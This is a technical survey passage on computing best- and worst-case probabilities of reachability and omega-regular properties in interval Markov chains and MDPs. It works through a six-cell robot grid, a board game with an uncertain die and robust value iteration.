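In *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains*, Dutreix and Coogan (2018) aimed to compute the probabilities as well as study the complexity of finding them. They used the interpretation in which probabilities can change, and built the product of the chain with a Rabin automaton.

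A run of a Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it cannot leave, and this set is either accepting or rejecting. In an interval chain, nature can create or destroy such sets by giving probability 0 to transitions whose lower bound is 0.

Dutreix and Coogan prove that if two sets of states can each be made rejecting by some choice of probabilities, then a single choice can make their union rejecting. There is therefore a largest set that can be made rejecting, and the lowest probability of satisfying the property is 1 minus the highest probability of reaching that set.

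To find the largest rejecting set, the algorithm first groups states that can reach each other through possible transitions. A state is "leaky" if the run has some chance of leaving the group from it whatever nature chooses. This is the case if a transition out of the group has a lower bound above 0, or if the upper bounds of the transitions inside the group add up to less than 1. The algorithm removes leaky states, along with states that can't avoid leading to them, and regroups the rest. In a group without leaks, it looks for a Rabin pair (*F*, *I*) with a state of *I* in the group and no state of *F*. Such a pair would make the group accepting, so the algorithm treats those states of *I* as leaky and repeats the process. The groups that remain make up the set.

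The test case is an agent that moves at random over six cells: one green, two red and three white. The first property requires the agent to visit the green cell infinitely often and red cells only finitely often. From the green cell, the agent moves with probability at least 0.25 to a white cell, after which it alternates between two white cells forever. Each visit to the green cell therefore has at least a 0.25 chance of being the last, so the property has probability 0 whichever probabilities nature chooses.

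The second property requires that the agent visit red infinitely often only if it also visits green infinitely often. It fails only if the agent enters the one red cell that it can never leave. From the green cell, a hostile nature can send the agent there with probability 0.6. Nature must leave at least 0.35 for moves into the pair of white cells and 0.05 for staying put. The probability *x* of ending up in the white pair satisfies *x* = 0.35 + 0.05*x*, so *x* is about 0.368. A helpful nature never uses the transition to that red cell, so the property holds with probability 1.

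The highest probability is harder to find with this method if the automaton has more than one Rabin pair. In one of Dutreix and Coogan's examples, nature can make the first and second of three states accepting, or the second and third, but not all three at once, so there is no largest accepting set. They avoid the problem by building a second automaton for the negated property and computing the lowest probability of that property.

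Weininger and colleagues recognised the algorithm as ordinary model checking of the MDP in which nature's actions are the vertices. The algorithm looks for end components, and its search for leaky states finds them without listing any vertices. Ordinary model checking treats each Rabin pair separately, so the second automaton is unnecessary. In the three-state example, nature can make the second and third states accepting and steer the run to them from the first, so all three have a highest probability of 1.

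### When the two readings agree

Chen and colleagues prove that the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching a target are the same under both readings. Nature can imitate any fixed chain by making the same choice on every visit, so allowing it to change its choice can only widen the range or leave it the same. The range stays the same because, in an MDP, each extreme is attained by a positional policy, which picks the same distribution on every visit to a state and so is itself a fixed chain.

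This argument works whenever nature has an optimal policy that ignores the past. In an interval Markov chain, nature always has such a policy if acceptance depends only on which of the chain's own states recur. The result that Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger use for their certificates implies that nature can then play optimally by randomising over a few vertices in each state with fixed probabilities. A weighted average of vertices is a consistent distribution, so this policy also amounts to one fixed chain.

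The argument needs intervals that include their endpoints. Suppose a run moves from a state to the goal with probability *p* and otherwise stays where it is, and *p* may be any probability above 0. If *p* is fixed, however small, the run reaches the goal with probability 1. If nature may change *p* at each step, it can choose 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and the run reaches the goal with probability at most 1/2. Starting with smaller numbers brings this probability as close to 0 as desired. *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (Sproston, 2018) gives polynomial-time algorithms for both the fixed and changing readings that decide whether the highest or lowest probability of reaching a target is 0 or 1. The algorithms also identify cases where the probability can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 without getting there.

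Under the fixed reading, a controller can estimate the probabilities as it goes and adapt, which it cannot do under the changing reading. For a parity condition on the model's own states, this does not improve the worst-case guarantee, because nature's optimal positional policy is already one fixed model. Even a delivery robot that knew nature's worst choices in advance would reach its goal with probability at most 5/7. Learning may help when the true probabilities are more favourable, but the guarantee depends only on the worst case.

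Weininger and colleagues state this agreement for all Rabin conditions, but this is too broad, because a hostile nature may need memory under such conditions. Suppose a controller repeatedly transmits on channel 1 or channel 2. After each transmission, the model passes through the same state, from which interference hits channel 1 with an unknown probability between 0 and 1 and otherwise hits channel 2. The controller wins if the set of channels it uses infinitely often differs from the set that interference hits infinitely often. This is a Rabin condition with four pairs.

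If nature can change the probability of interference, it can always hit the channel that the controller has just used, so the controller wins with probability 0. If the probability is fixed, the controller can learn from the interference and win with probability 1. It uses channel 2 until interference first hits that channel, and channel 1 from then on. If interference never hits channel 2, the controller always uses a channel without interference. If interference does hit channel 2, the probability of a hit there is above 0, so interference will keep hitting channel 2 while the controller uses only channel 1.

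### The word *xyxz*

Weininger and colleagues point out that the readings can give different results when the property needs an automaton, even without a controller. Their example is a property that allows only one infinite word, *xyxz* repeated forever.

One example is a chain with three states labelled *x*, *y* and *z*. From *x* the run moves to *y* with probability *p* and to *z* with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* can be anything from 0 to 1. From *y* and *z* it always returns to *x*. To produce the word, the run must alternate between *y* and *z* each time it leaves *x*.

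If *p* is fixed, each repetition of *xyxz* has probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. The probability of *k* repetitions in a row is at most (1/4)^*k*, which tends to 0, so the word has probability 0 for every *p*. If nature may change *p*, it can alternate between 1 and 0 on successive visits to *x*, starting with 1, which produces the word with probability 1.

Nature can alternate in this way with a positional policy on the product, but not on the chain, because the product gives memory to nature as well as to the controller. The automaton's state must record whether *y* or *z* is due next, so the product contains two copies of *x*, and nature picks *p* = 1 in the first and *p* = 0 in the second.

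Dutreix and Coogan openly accept that the probability of a transition in their product can depend on the history of the run. For the fixed reading, Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger require all copies of a state to have the same distribution. The choices are then no longer independent, so the reduction to an MDP fails, and they use the existential theory of the reals instead.

### What the bounds mean for a fixed system

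Most algorithms for omega-regular properties compute values for a changing nature. Their results remain sound for a fixed system, because a changing nature can make every choice a fixed one can. A policy that guarantees a probability of 0.7 against a changing nature achieves at least 0.7 in every fixed model within the bounds. No policy in any such model can exceed the best-case probability computed for a changing nature.

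But the bounds may be loose. For the property "the run does not produce *xyxz* forever", the computed worst-case probability is 0, although the property holds with probability 1 in every fixed chain. The best case can also mislead a designer who must build one set of probabilities into a system. The computed best-case probability of producing *xyxz* forever is 1, but the actual probability is 0 in every such design.

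A simple check of nature's optimal positional policy on the product identifies many cases in which the bound is exact. If the policy chooses the same distribution in all copies of each model state and action, it describes one fixed model, which attains the bound. If the choices differ between copies, the bound may be loose.

The opposite mistake, treating a changing probability as fixed, is more dangerous. Suppose *x* is a merged state that stands for two real states, one leading to *y* and the other to *z*, and the real system alternates between them. An engineer who assumed a fixed *p* would conclude that the pattern *xyxz* can't repeat forever, but the real system repeats it forever on every run.

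### Links between probabilities

The main criticism of interval models is that they ignore links between probabilities. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes (2019)* calls analysis with intervals "often too pessimistic" and gives the example of a coin in an agent's environment. The chance of heads may be unknown, but it shouldn't depend on the agent's memory. In an interval model it can, because each memory state has its own copy of the coin flip.

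For example, suppose a run succeeds if a coin comes up heads and then tails, and fails otherwise. The probability *p* of heads is unknown but lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The first state of the model leads to the second with probability *p*, and the second leads to success with probability 1 − *p*.

The true probability of success is *p*(1 − *p*). It is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and lowest at either end of the interval, where it equals 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the interval model, each step has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and nature sets the two separately. It can choose 0.2 for both, which gives 0.04, or 0.8 for both, which gives 0.64, so the computed range is more than six times as wide as the true one.

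The same number appears in two places here, and nature can give it a different value in each. Making nature keep its choices fixed wouldn't help, since the run visits each state at most once. The two copies of *x* in the product for *xyxz* cause the same problem as the two coin flips.

Nature can do this because interval models are rectangular, meaning that each state and action has its own separate bounds. Rectangularity also makes the problem tractable, because an algorithm can find nature's best choice for each state and action separately.

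Ignoring links between probabilities doesn't always make the interval model less precise. If the run succeeds when the coin comes up heads twice, the true probability is *p*², which ranges from 0.04 to 0.64. The interval model gives the same range because the same value of *p* is worst for both steps. The model is too pessimistic only when the worst choices in different places require different values of *p*. If the probabilities come from separate components, there may be no link to ignore. The criticism is therefore strongest for models in which one physical quantity, such as the quality of a radio channel, affects many transitions in opposite directions.

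### Parametric models and coupled uncertainty sets

A parametric Markov chain or MDP keeps the links by writing transition probabilities as expressions in shared parameters, such as *p* and 1 − *p*. For the coin, the probability of success is the polynomial *p*(1 − *p*), whose range is easy to find. With many parameters and loops in the model, the expressions become much larger, and there is no general shortcut for optimising them.

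Requiring some of an interval chain's unknown probabilities to be equal is enough to cause this difficulty. Interval chains that allow such requirements are called augmented interval Markov chains. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class (2024)*, a survey of such problems, Chonev proved that reachability in these chains is exactly as hard as the existential theory of the reals, and so is an approximate version of the problem. Without the equalities, reachability takes polynomial time.

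The same difficulty arises when the probabilities are fixed and the property is given by an automaton, even if the chain contains no explicit links. *LTL Model Checking of Interval Markov Chains* (Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell, 2013) shows that the probability of a property in a fixed chain can encode any polynomial of a general kind. The chain repeatedly picks one of several biased coins at random and flips it. Coins with known probabilities stand for constants, and coins with unknown probabilities stand for variables. Heads on a variable's coin contributes a factor *x* and tails a factor 1 − *x*. The property lists the sequences of flips that match the terms of the polynomial, so its probability is the value of the polynomial divided by a known constant. Deciding whether some choice of the unknowns lifts that probability above a threshold therefore means deciding whether the polynomial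 can exceed the threshold times that constant.

Benedikt and colleagues show that LTL properties can be checked under the fixed reading using exponential memory, or polynomial memory if the number of unknown probabilities is limited in advance. They also give a practical method based on expectation maximisation, a standard technique in machine learning. It starts with some values for the unknown probabilities and works out how often accepted runs use each uncertain transition. It then gives more probability to the transitions that accepted runs use often, and repeats. Each round yields a chain at least as good as the last, but the process may settle on values that are not the best possible. The method finds a probability that some fixed chain achieves, so the true maximum under the fixed reading lies between that probability and the maximum under the changing reading. If the two are close,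 the engineer has almost the exact answer without solving the hard problem.

Researchers on robust MDPs instead couple the uncertainty sets of different states or actions only in limited ways. Grand-Clément's lecture notes distinguish two kinds of rectangularity. In the stricter kind, which interval MDPs satisfy, nature chooses separately for every state and action. In the looser kind, called s-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for every state, but its choices for the actions in one state may depend on each other. Standard algorithms still work for s-rectangularity after some adaptation, but the corresponding game has simultaneous moves instead of turns. S-rectangularity also can't link the coin's two flips, because they belong to different states.

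The notes also cover sets that link different states. In a model called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", only a limited number of states may deviate from their expected probabilities. This rules out all states taking their worst probabilities at once, which is often why a rectangular worst case is so pessimistic. But nature's choice in one state now depends on how many deviations it has used elsewhere, so an algorithm can no longer treat the states one at a time.

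## A robot on a six-cell grid: best and worst cases for long-run properties

Weininger and colleagues tried their construction on a robot that moves between six cells. They took the grid from Dutreix and Coogan, whose agent moved at random, and let the robot choose its direction. A force of unknown strength pulls the robot towards two red cells that it can never leave. The model is small enough to derive every result by hand, but nature's choices still determine which sets of cells the robot can stay in forever.

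### The model

From left to right, the top row of the grid contains the cells *q*₀, *q*₁ and *q*₂, and the bottom row contains *q*₃, *q*₄ and *q*₅. The robot starts in *q*₀.

| Cell | Colour | Moves with a certain outcome | Move with an uncertain outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *q*₀ | white | down to *q*₃ | right: *q*₁ (0.1 to 0.5), *q*₃ (0.3 to 0.6) or *q*₄ (0.3 to 0.6) |
| *q*₁ | green | left to *q*₀, right to *q*₂, down to *q*₄ | none |
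| *q*₂ | white | down to *q*₅ | left: *q*₁, *q*₄ or *q*₅, with the same three intervals |
| *q*₃ | red | stay | none |
| *q*₄ | white | left to *q*₃, right to *q*₅ | up: *q*₁ (0 to 0.6) or no movement (0.4 to 1) |
| *q*₅ | red | stay | none |

When the robot moves right from *q*₀, the force may pull it down into *q*₄ or back into *q*₃. This move has three vertices, with probabilities listed in the order *q*₁, *q*₃, *q*₄: (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). None of them gives *q*₁ its upper bound of 0.5, because *q*₃ and *q*₄ have a combined probability of at least 0.6. Moving up from *q*₄ has two vertices. At one, the robot reaches *q*₁ with probability 0.6, and at the other, it stays in *q*₄ with probability 1.

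The robot has twelve moves, counting the two ways of staying put, so the vertex game has six states for the robot and twelve for nature. Nature has more than one action in only three of its states. The robot has 36 positional policies and nature has 18.

### Reaching *q*₂

The simplest property in the case study is that the robot gets from *q*₀ to *q*₂. Moving down from *q*₀ leaves the robot in *q*₃ permanently, so it has to go right. If it lands in *q*₁, it can go right again and is certain to reach *q*₂, but if it lands in *q*₃, it has failed.

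If the robot lands in *q*₄, the outcome depends on nature. A hostile nature can set the probability of moving up to 0. The robot then stays in *q*₄ however often it tries to move up, and its other two moves lead to red cells. This makes *q*₄ as bad as *q*₃, so the robot succeeds only if its first move takes it to *q*₁. The worst-case probability of success is therefore 0.1, the lowest probability nature can give to reaching *q*₁ on that move.

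In the best case, the robot moves up from *q*₄ with probability 0.6. The chance that it is still in *q*₄ after *n* attempts is 0.4^*n*, which tends to 0, so it leaves with probability 1. This makes *q*₄ as good as *q*₁, and the robot fails only if its first move takes it to *q*₃. That has probability at least 0.3, so the best-case probability is 0.7.

The upper bound of 0.6 on moving up has no effect on the best case. Even if the probability were fixed at 0.01, the robot would still get out eventually, after 100 attempts on average. The lower bound of 0 strongly affects the worst case. If it were one in a million instead, a hostile nature could delay the robot in *q*₄ but not keep it there. Nature's best strategy would then be to send the robot to *q*₃ as often as possible, with probability 0.6, and the worst-case probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.4.

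### Green infinitely often, red only finitely often

Dutreix and Coogan used the same two long-run properties. The first has one Rabin pair, with *F* = {*q*₃, *q*₅} and *I* = {*q*₁}. The colours belong to the cells, so the property needs no separate automaton and no product.

To satisfy the property, the robot has to keep returning to *q*₁. It can leave *q*₁ in three directions. If it goes left, it has to return by the uncertain move from *q*₀, and if it goes right, by the uncertain move from *q*₂. No outcome of either move can have a probability above 0.6, so each attempt to return ends in the bottom row with probability at least 0.4, and the robot can't keep returning this way forever. If nature also traps it in *q*₄, it can't return from the bottom row, and the probability of visiting *q*₁ infinitely often is 0 whatever the robot does.

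With nature's help, the robot can go down from *q*₁ to *q*₄ and keep trying to move up until it is back in *q*₁. It can repeat this cycle forever without risk of entering a red cell. It only has to avoid *q*₃ on its first move, and the probability of that is at most 0.7. The property therefore has a worst-case probability of 0 and a best-case probability of 0.7.

The gap between these numbers comes mostly from a change in the end components. If the probability of moving up is positive, *q*₁ and *q*₄ form an end component with the moves down and up. If it is 0, *q*₄ forms an end component by itself and *q*₁ doesn't belong to any.

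An analyst who overlooked this could report a guarantee of 0.4 when the true one is 0. Suppose the analyst computed the end components of one typical model, in which moving up succeeds with probability 0.3, and then let nature vary the probabilities only to keep the robot from reaching the good component. That component would be {*q*₁, *q*₄}, and the robot would reach it with probability at least 0.4.

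### Red infinitely often only if green infinitely often

A run satisfies the second property by either visiting green infinitely often or eventually staying on white cells. The Rabin pair for the first case has an empty *F* and the green cell as *I*. The pair for the second case has the red and green cells as *F* and the white cells as *I*.

Nature can't violate this property by trapping the robot in *q*₄. Suppose the robot always goes down from *q*₁ and up from *q*₄. If moving up works infinitely often, the robot visits green infinitely often. If it eventually stops working, the robot stays in *q*₄, which is white. The robot satisfies the property either way, even if nature changes the probabilities at every step.

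The robot therefore wins with certainty once it is in *q*₁ or *q*₄, and loses if its first move takes it to *q*₃. The first move ends in *q*₃ with probability between 0.3 and 0.6, so the probability of winning is 0.4 in the worst case and 0.7 in the best case.

| Property | Worst case | Nature's choices in the worst case | Best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reach *q*₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 for *q*₁; trap in *q*₄ | 0.7 |
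| green infinitely often, red finitely often | 0 | trap in *q*₄ | 0.7 |
| red infinitely often only if green infinitely often | 0.4 | 0.6 for *q*₃ | 0.7 |

The guarantee of 0.4 may be less useful to an engineer than it seems, because a robot that stays in *q*₄ forever satisfies the second property even though it may never visit the green cell. An engineer who wants regular visits to the green cell needs the first property, which the robot has no guarantee of satisfying.

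The robot does better on both properties than Dutreix and Coogan's agent, which has no controller. Starting from *q*₀, their agent satisfies the first property with probability 0 even in the best case, and the second with probability between 0.274 and 0.7. However, the controller isn't the only difference between the two examples. In the original grid, for example, *q*₂ and *q*₄ are the two white cells that the agent can never leave.

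### Solving the worst case

To compute the worst case, Weininger and colleagues build the vertex game and find the controller's optimal policy in it, using a 2006 algorithm by Chatterjee and Henzinger. They then fix this policy and compute nature's best reply.

The algorithm uses strategy improvement, which is related to the policy iteration that Satia and Lave adapted in 1973. It starts with a positional policy for the controller, computes the policy's value from every state against nature's best response, improves the policy and repeats. Each new policy is better than the last and there are finitely many positional policies, so the algorithm ends with an optimal one.

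For a long-run property, finding an improvement can require changing several choices at once. For the second property, suppose the robot starts with a policy of going down from *q*₀ and *q*₂, right from *q*₁ and left from *q*₄. Every run ends in a red cell, so the probability of success is 0 from every state, and no move leads to a state with a higher value. Changing only the move in *q*₁ to "down" doesn't help, because the robot then goes on from *q*₄ to *q*₃. Changing only the move in *q*₄ to "up" doesn't help either, because nature would let the robot reach *q*₁, from which it goes right to *q*₂ and then down to *q*₅.

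But if the robot makes both changes, it wins from *q*₁ and *q*₄ with probability 1. So the algorithm has to compare the values of neighbouring states and also search among states of equal value for a set in which the controller can satisfy the Rabin condition.

After this change, *q*₁ and *q*₄ have value 1. Going right from *q*₀ now guarantees 0.4, compared with 0 for going down, so the robot switches to going right. It also switches to going left from *q*₂, since that move reaches *q*₁ or *q*₄ with positive probability whatever nature does. No further change improves the policy.

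The second step fixes the robot's policy, which leaves nature as the only player and turns the game into an MDP. Nature then maximises the probability of reaching an end component in which it can violate every Rabin pair. Under the policy just found, the robot can reach three end components from *q*₀: *q*₃ alone, *q*₄ alone, and *q*₁ with *q*₄. For the second property, only *q*₃ violates both pairs. Nature can send the robot there with probability 0.6, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.4. For the first property, staying in *q*₄ also violates the pair, so under the same policy nature can make the robot fail with probability 1 by trapping it in *q*₄ whenever it avoids *q*₃.

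Weininger and colleagues state that the procedure also yields a worst-case MDP, a single choice of probabilities within the bounds under which the controller can do no better than its guarantee. On the grid, the worst-case MDP for the second property sends the robot to *q*₁, *q*₃ and *q*₄ with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and any consistent choice works in *q*₄. But under some Rabin conditions, as in the example with two interfering radio channels, nature's best reply needs memory, and there may be no single MDP that limits the controller to its guarantee.

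The procedure takes time exponential in the size of the vertex game, which can itself be exponentially larger than the interval MDP. Dutreix and Coogan (2022), in *Abstraction-based synthesis for stochastic systems with omega-regular objectives*, instead split the worst-case problem into two steps on the product of the interval MDP and a Rabin automaton. They first construct the greatest permanent winning components, then maximise the probability of reaching them under the worst choice of probabilities within the intervals. On the six-cell grid, *q*₁ and *q*₄ serve as these components for the second property, and the robot reaches them with probability at least 0.4.

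Dutreix and Coogan build their interval MDPs by dividing a continuous state space into regions, and each action stands for one of finitely many modes of the system. The intervals reflect both the system's randomness and how coarsely the analyst has divided the space. Dutreix and Coogan also measure how far the resulting controller may be from optimal, and use a heuristic to divide the regions further until this measure meets the user's target.

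### The best case without building the game

In the best case the vertex game is an MDP, which ordinary model checking solves in time polynomial in its size. But this MDP still has one action for every vertex, so it too can be exponentially larger than the interval MDP. Weininger and colleagues therefore give a second procedure, which works directly on the intervals:

1. For each Rabin pair (*F*, *I*), make a copy of the interval MDP in which the run can never leave a state of *F* once it has entered it.
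2. Find the maximal end components of the copy, meaning those that are not part of a larger one, on the assumption that nature cooperates.
3. If a maximal end component contains a state of *I*, add all its states to a set *W* of winning states.
4. After treating every pair, compute the highest probability of reaching *W* in the original interval MDP.

The first step stops the search from including states of *F* in longer cycles. Each state of *F* now forms its own component, which the third step ignores because *F* and *I* share no states.

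The second step can use the interval bounds directly, without a list of vertices. Nature can keep an action inside a set of states if every outcome outside the set has a lower bound of 0 and the upper bounds of the outcomes inside add up to at least 1. This is the opposite of the "leaky" condition that Dutreix and Coogan used for interval Markov chains, applied to actions instead of states. The procedure discards actions that fail this test and states with no actions left. It repeats this until nothing changes, splitting the set whenever its states can no longer all reach each other.

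For the first property on the grid, the copy is the same as the original because the robot already can't leave the red cells. The four other cells can all reach each other. Moving right from *q*₀ fails the test because the probability of ending in *q*₃ has a lower bound of 0.3, and moving down leads directly to *q*₃, so *q*₀ has no actions left. *q*₂ also drops out because both its moves can end in *q*₅ and nature can't prevent it. Removing *q*₀ and *q*₂ rules out going left or right from *q*₁, and going left or right from *q*₄ leads to a red cell. The remaining moves, down from *q*₁ and up from *q*₄, form an end component containing the green cell. *W* is therefore {*q*₁, *q*₄}, and the robot reaches it with probability at most 0.7.

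For the second property, the first pair gives the same component, since its *F* is empty. For the second pair, the procedure makes the green cell absorbing as well. The cell *q*₄, which is white, now forms an end component by itself because nature can give the upward move probability 0. Since *q*₄ is already in *W*, the result is again 0.7.

In the doctoral thesis *Solving Stochastic Games Reliably*, which includes the 2019 paper, Weininger (2022) explains why the best case allows this shortcut. Nature and the controller have the same aim, so nature never has to remove a transition that the controller needs. Separate states for nature are also unnecessary, because the same player makes all the choices. The final step can use a linear program for the MDP, with the interval bounds as extra constraints. Every step takes polynomial time and the procedure runs once for each Rabin pair, so the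 total time is polynomial in the size of the interval MDP.

An engineer can also use the result to choose the robot's transition probabilities. For either long-run property, the probability of going from *q*₀ to *q*₃ should be 0.3. The engineer can divide the other 0.7 between *q*₁ and *q*₄ in any way the intervals allow, because the robot wins from both cells. For the first property, the probability of moving up from *q*₄ must also be positive, and raising it makes the robot visit the green cell more often.

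### Why subtracting from 1 fails

In interval Markov chains, the much faster best-case procedure can also handle the worst case, by subtracting the highest probability of the negated property from 1. This can fail once there is a controller, as in the earlier example of the robot with two routes. Dutreix and Coogan's version of the grid is an interval Markov chain, so subtraction is sound there. An agent starting in *q*₀ violates the second property with probability at least 0.3, so it satisfies the property with probability at most 0.7.

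With a controller on the same grid, the error from subtraction can be large. To violate the second property, the robot has to visit red infinitely often and green only finitely often. If the robot and nature both act to maximize the probability of a violation, the robot goes down from *q*₀ and stays in *q*₃, so that probability is 1. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0, but the correct worst-case probability of satisfying the property is 0.4. For reaching *q*₂, subtraction also gives 0, but the correct value is 0.1. Subtraction gives the right answer for the first long-run property only because the robot can't guarantee a positive probability of satisfying it.

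The reason is visible in the order of the two optimisations. Write P for the probability that the run satisfies the property, given a policy for the controller and a behaviour of nature. The probability of the negated property is then 1 − P, and

1 − sup over policies of sup over nature of (1 − P) = inf over policies of inf over nature of P.

If the controller and nature both try to violate a property, the probability of satisfying it is the inf of P over both policies and nature. The worst-case probability is the sup over policies of the inf over nature of P, because there the controller tries to satisfy the property. The two are equal in an interval Markov chain, which has only one policy, but the first can be much lower when the controller has a choice of actions. It is still a valid lower bound on the worst-case probability, because a controller that tries to satisfy the property never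 does worse than one that tries to violate it. On the grid, this bound is 0 for all three properties, which is uninformative because every probability is at least 0.

A correct formula that uses the negated property is

worst-case probability = 1 − inf over policies of sup over nature of (1 − P).

In the worst case, the controller minimizes the probability of a violation while nature maximizes it, so subtracting that probability from 1 still requires solving a two-player game. Subtraction does work for the best case, where the highest probability of a property is 1 minus the lowest probability of its negation, as long as the controller and nature cooperate in both computations.

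### Models that already have two players

Suppose an intruder controls the robot whenever it is in *q*₄ and wants to keep it from reaching *q*₂. The model then has two opposing players even before the intervals are taken into account. Weininger calls such a model a bounded-parameter stochastic game. The robot controls nature's twelve states if nature is helpful, and the intruder controls them if nature is hostile.

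If nature is hostile, the robot still reaches *q*₂ with probability 0.1. The intruder makes no difference, because nature could already trap the robot in *q*₄. If nature is helpful, the intruder sends the robot from *q*₄ to a red cell, so the robot has to reach *q*₁ directly. Nature's best choice is the vertex that gives *q*₁ a probability of 0.4, so the best-case probability falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Using the upper bound for *q*₁ instead would give 0.5, which no consistent distribution allows.

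If the intruder instead opposes one of the long-run properties, the robot's probability of success is 0 even with nature's help. The robot can no longer use the cycle between *q*₁ and *q*₄, and it risks falling into the bottom row on every other way back to *q*₁.

Weininger proves that for every bounded-parameter stochastic game, the players in the new game can reproduce any behaviour of nature, whatever the property and whichever player nature helps. The construction also extends to games in which both players move at the same time, but nature then needs a new state for each pair of actions rather than for each action.

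The polynomial-time procedure for the best case does not extend to a game with an intruder. It requires one player to make every choice, and such a game still has two opposing players even when nature is helpful.

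## A board game with uncertain dice: computing without building the game

In First Orchard, a children's board game, the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. There are four trees with four pieces of fruit each, and the raven starts five steps away. Each round, a player throws a six-sided die. Four faces each show a type of fruit, and the player picks a piece of that type if any are left. The basket face lets the player pick any fruit, and the raven face moves the raven one step closer. The players win or lose together, so one controller can represent all of them. It only has to decide which fruit to take when the basket comes up.

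Volk and colleagues use this game as the running example in their tutorial on the model checker Storm. Their model has about 22,500 states, and with a fair die the players win with probability 0.6314 if they choose well. If the probability of each face can be anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of 1/6, the players win with probability 0.7961 in the best case and 0.4315 in the worst. Volk and colleagues note that this change of up to 1/36 affects the result much more than the players' decisions do. With a fair die the game lasts 21 or 22 rounds on average, so a small bias has many chances to take effect.

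The die's six lower bounds add up to 30/36. The remaining 6/36 is enough to raise exactly three faces to their upper bounds, so the uncertainty set has 20 vertices, one for each choice of three faces. The players can throw the die in 3,120 positions, which would give nature 62,400 moves in the vertex game. That is still manageable, but the uncertainty set for a 20-sided die with intervals of the same kind would have 184,756 vertices. An algorithm doesn't need to list them, because it can find nature's best vertex by sorting the outcomes.

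### Nature's choice in one step

Suppose one cherry is left and the raven is one step away. The players lose if they throw the raven and win if they throw the cherry or the basket. The other three faces show fruit that has run out, so the players throw again from the same position. Let *v* be their probability of winning from this position.

A hostile nature first gives every face its lower bound of 5/36, then distributes the remaining 6/36, starting with the worst outcome for the players. The raven face gets 2/36, which brings it to its upper bound, and then two of the three useless faces get 2/36 each. The players win on this throw with probability 10/36 and lose with probability 7/36, so *v* = 10/17, about 0.588. A helpful nature distributes the 6/36 from the best outcome down, which gives 14/19, about 0.737. With a fair die, the probability is 2/3.

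The same greedy procedure finds the most damaging distribution for any interval bounds. Suppose a distribution gives some outcome more than its lower bound while a worse outcome is still below its upper bound. Moving a little probability from the better outcome to the worse one lowers the average, so that distribution wasn't the most damaging. Apart from ties between outcomes of equal value, only the greedy distribution allows no such move. It also has at most one probability strictly between its bounds, so it is a vertex.

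Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, say this step takes about *n* log *n* operations for *n* states, nearly all of them to sort the states by value. The same ordering works for every action in the model. Haddad and Monmege take the step from Sen and colleagues, and Givan, Leach and Dean had already used the ordering in 2000. Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, also work directly on the intervals, because turning the model into a two-player game would add an exponential factor to the complexity.

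The figure of 0.4315 assumes that nature can load the die differently in every position. In the position above, nature favours the raven and two fruits that have run out, but at the start of the game no fruit has run out. A real die has the same bias on every throw, so a single biased die within these bounds would give the players a probability of winning between 0.4315 and 0.7961. Finding the exact range for such a die requires a parametric model. Volk and colleagues report that the formula for the winning probability is already very large in a version of the game with only 90 states, although Storm can analyse parametric models without computing the formula.

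### Robust value iteration

In most positions, the values of the outcomes are not known in advance. Robust value iteration starts with a guess for every state and improves all the guesses together. If *v*(*s*) is the current guess for state *s*, the next one is

*v*′(*s*) = max over actions *a* of min over consistent distributions *p* of the sum over next states *s*′ of *p*(*s*′) · *v*(*s*′).

The greedy procedure computes the minimum. The goal always has value 1 and the trap always has value 0. For the best case, a maximum replaces the minimum.

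For the delivery robot with two routes, only the junction *s* needs updating. A hostile nature holds the short route to 0.6. On the long route, the lower bounds are 0.5 for the goal, 0.05 for the trap and 0.1 for the return to *s*, which leaves 0.35 to hand out. The trap takes 0.15 and the return takes the other 0.2. The update is therefore

*v*′ = max(0.6, 0.5 + 0.3*v*).

| Updates | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 | Gap |
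| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 0.722 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.711 | 0.717 | 0.005 |

Both columns approach 5/7, about 0.714. The first column gives the probability of success that the robot can guarantee within a limited number of moves. With one move, the short route is better and guarantees 0.6. With two moves, the robot does best to try the long route first and take the short route if it returns to *s*, which guarantees 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68. The second column gives the probability of staying out of the trap that the robot can guarantee for the same number of moves.

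Value iteration on the vertex game would compute the same numbers in two half-steps. It would first give each of nature's states the lowest average value that any of its vertices yields, then give each of the controller's states the highest value among its actions. Because the minimum over all consistent distributions equals the minimum over the vertices, one robust update gives the same result as both half-steps. Meggendorfer and colleagues call this an implicit update because it has the same effect as updating the game, without storing the game.

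### When to stop

Both columns of the table are needed to show how close the answer is. Many programs compute only the first and stop when an update changes no value by more than a small threshold. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) points out that this stopping rule gives no evidence about the remaining error, because the computed numbers approach the true value from one side only.

Haddad and Monmege demonstrate the problem with a Markov chain of 21 states in a row. The run starts in the middle, with the goal at one end and a trap at the other. From the middle, the run moves one step left or right with equal probability. From any other state between the ends, it moves one step further out with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the middle. By symmetry, it reaches the goal with probability 1/2.

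The value of the middle state starts at 0 and stays there for nine updates, because the goal is ten steps away. The tenth update raises it to 1/1024 and changes nothing else. This change is below a threshold of 0.001, so the model checker PRISM stopped, reported that the iteration had converged, and returned 0.000977. A threshold on the relative change gave a better result, but still only 0.198 after 780 updates.

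Whether such an error is dangerous depends on the question. Apart from rounding, the numbers computed from below never exceed the true value. An engineer who wants to show that a robot delivers its parcel with probability at least 0.7 can therefore stop as soon as the computed value passes 0.7. But if the state at the end of the row is a crash, a program that stops early could report a crash probability of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.5.

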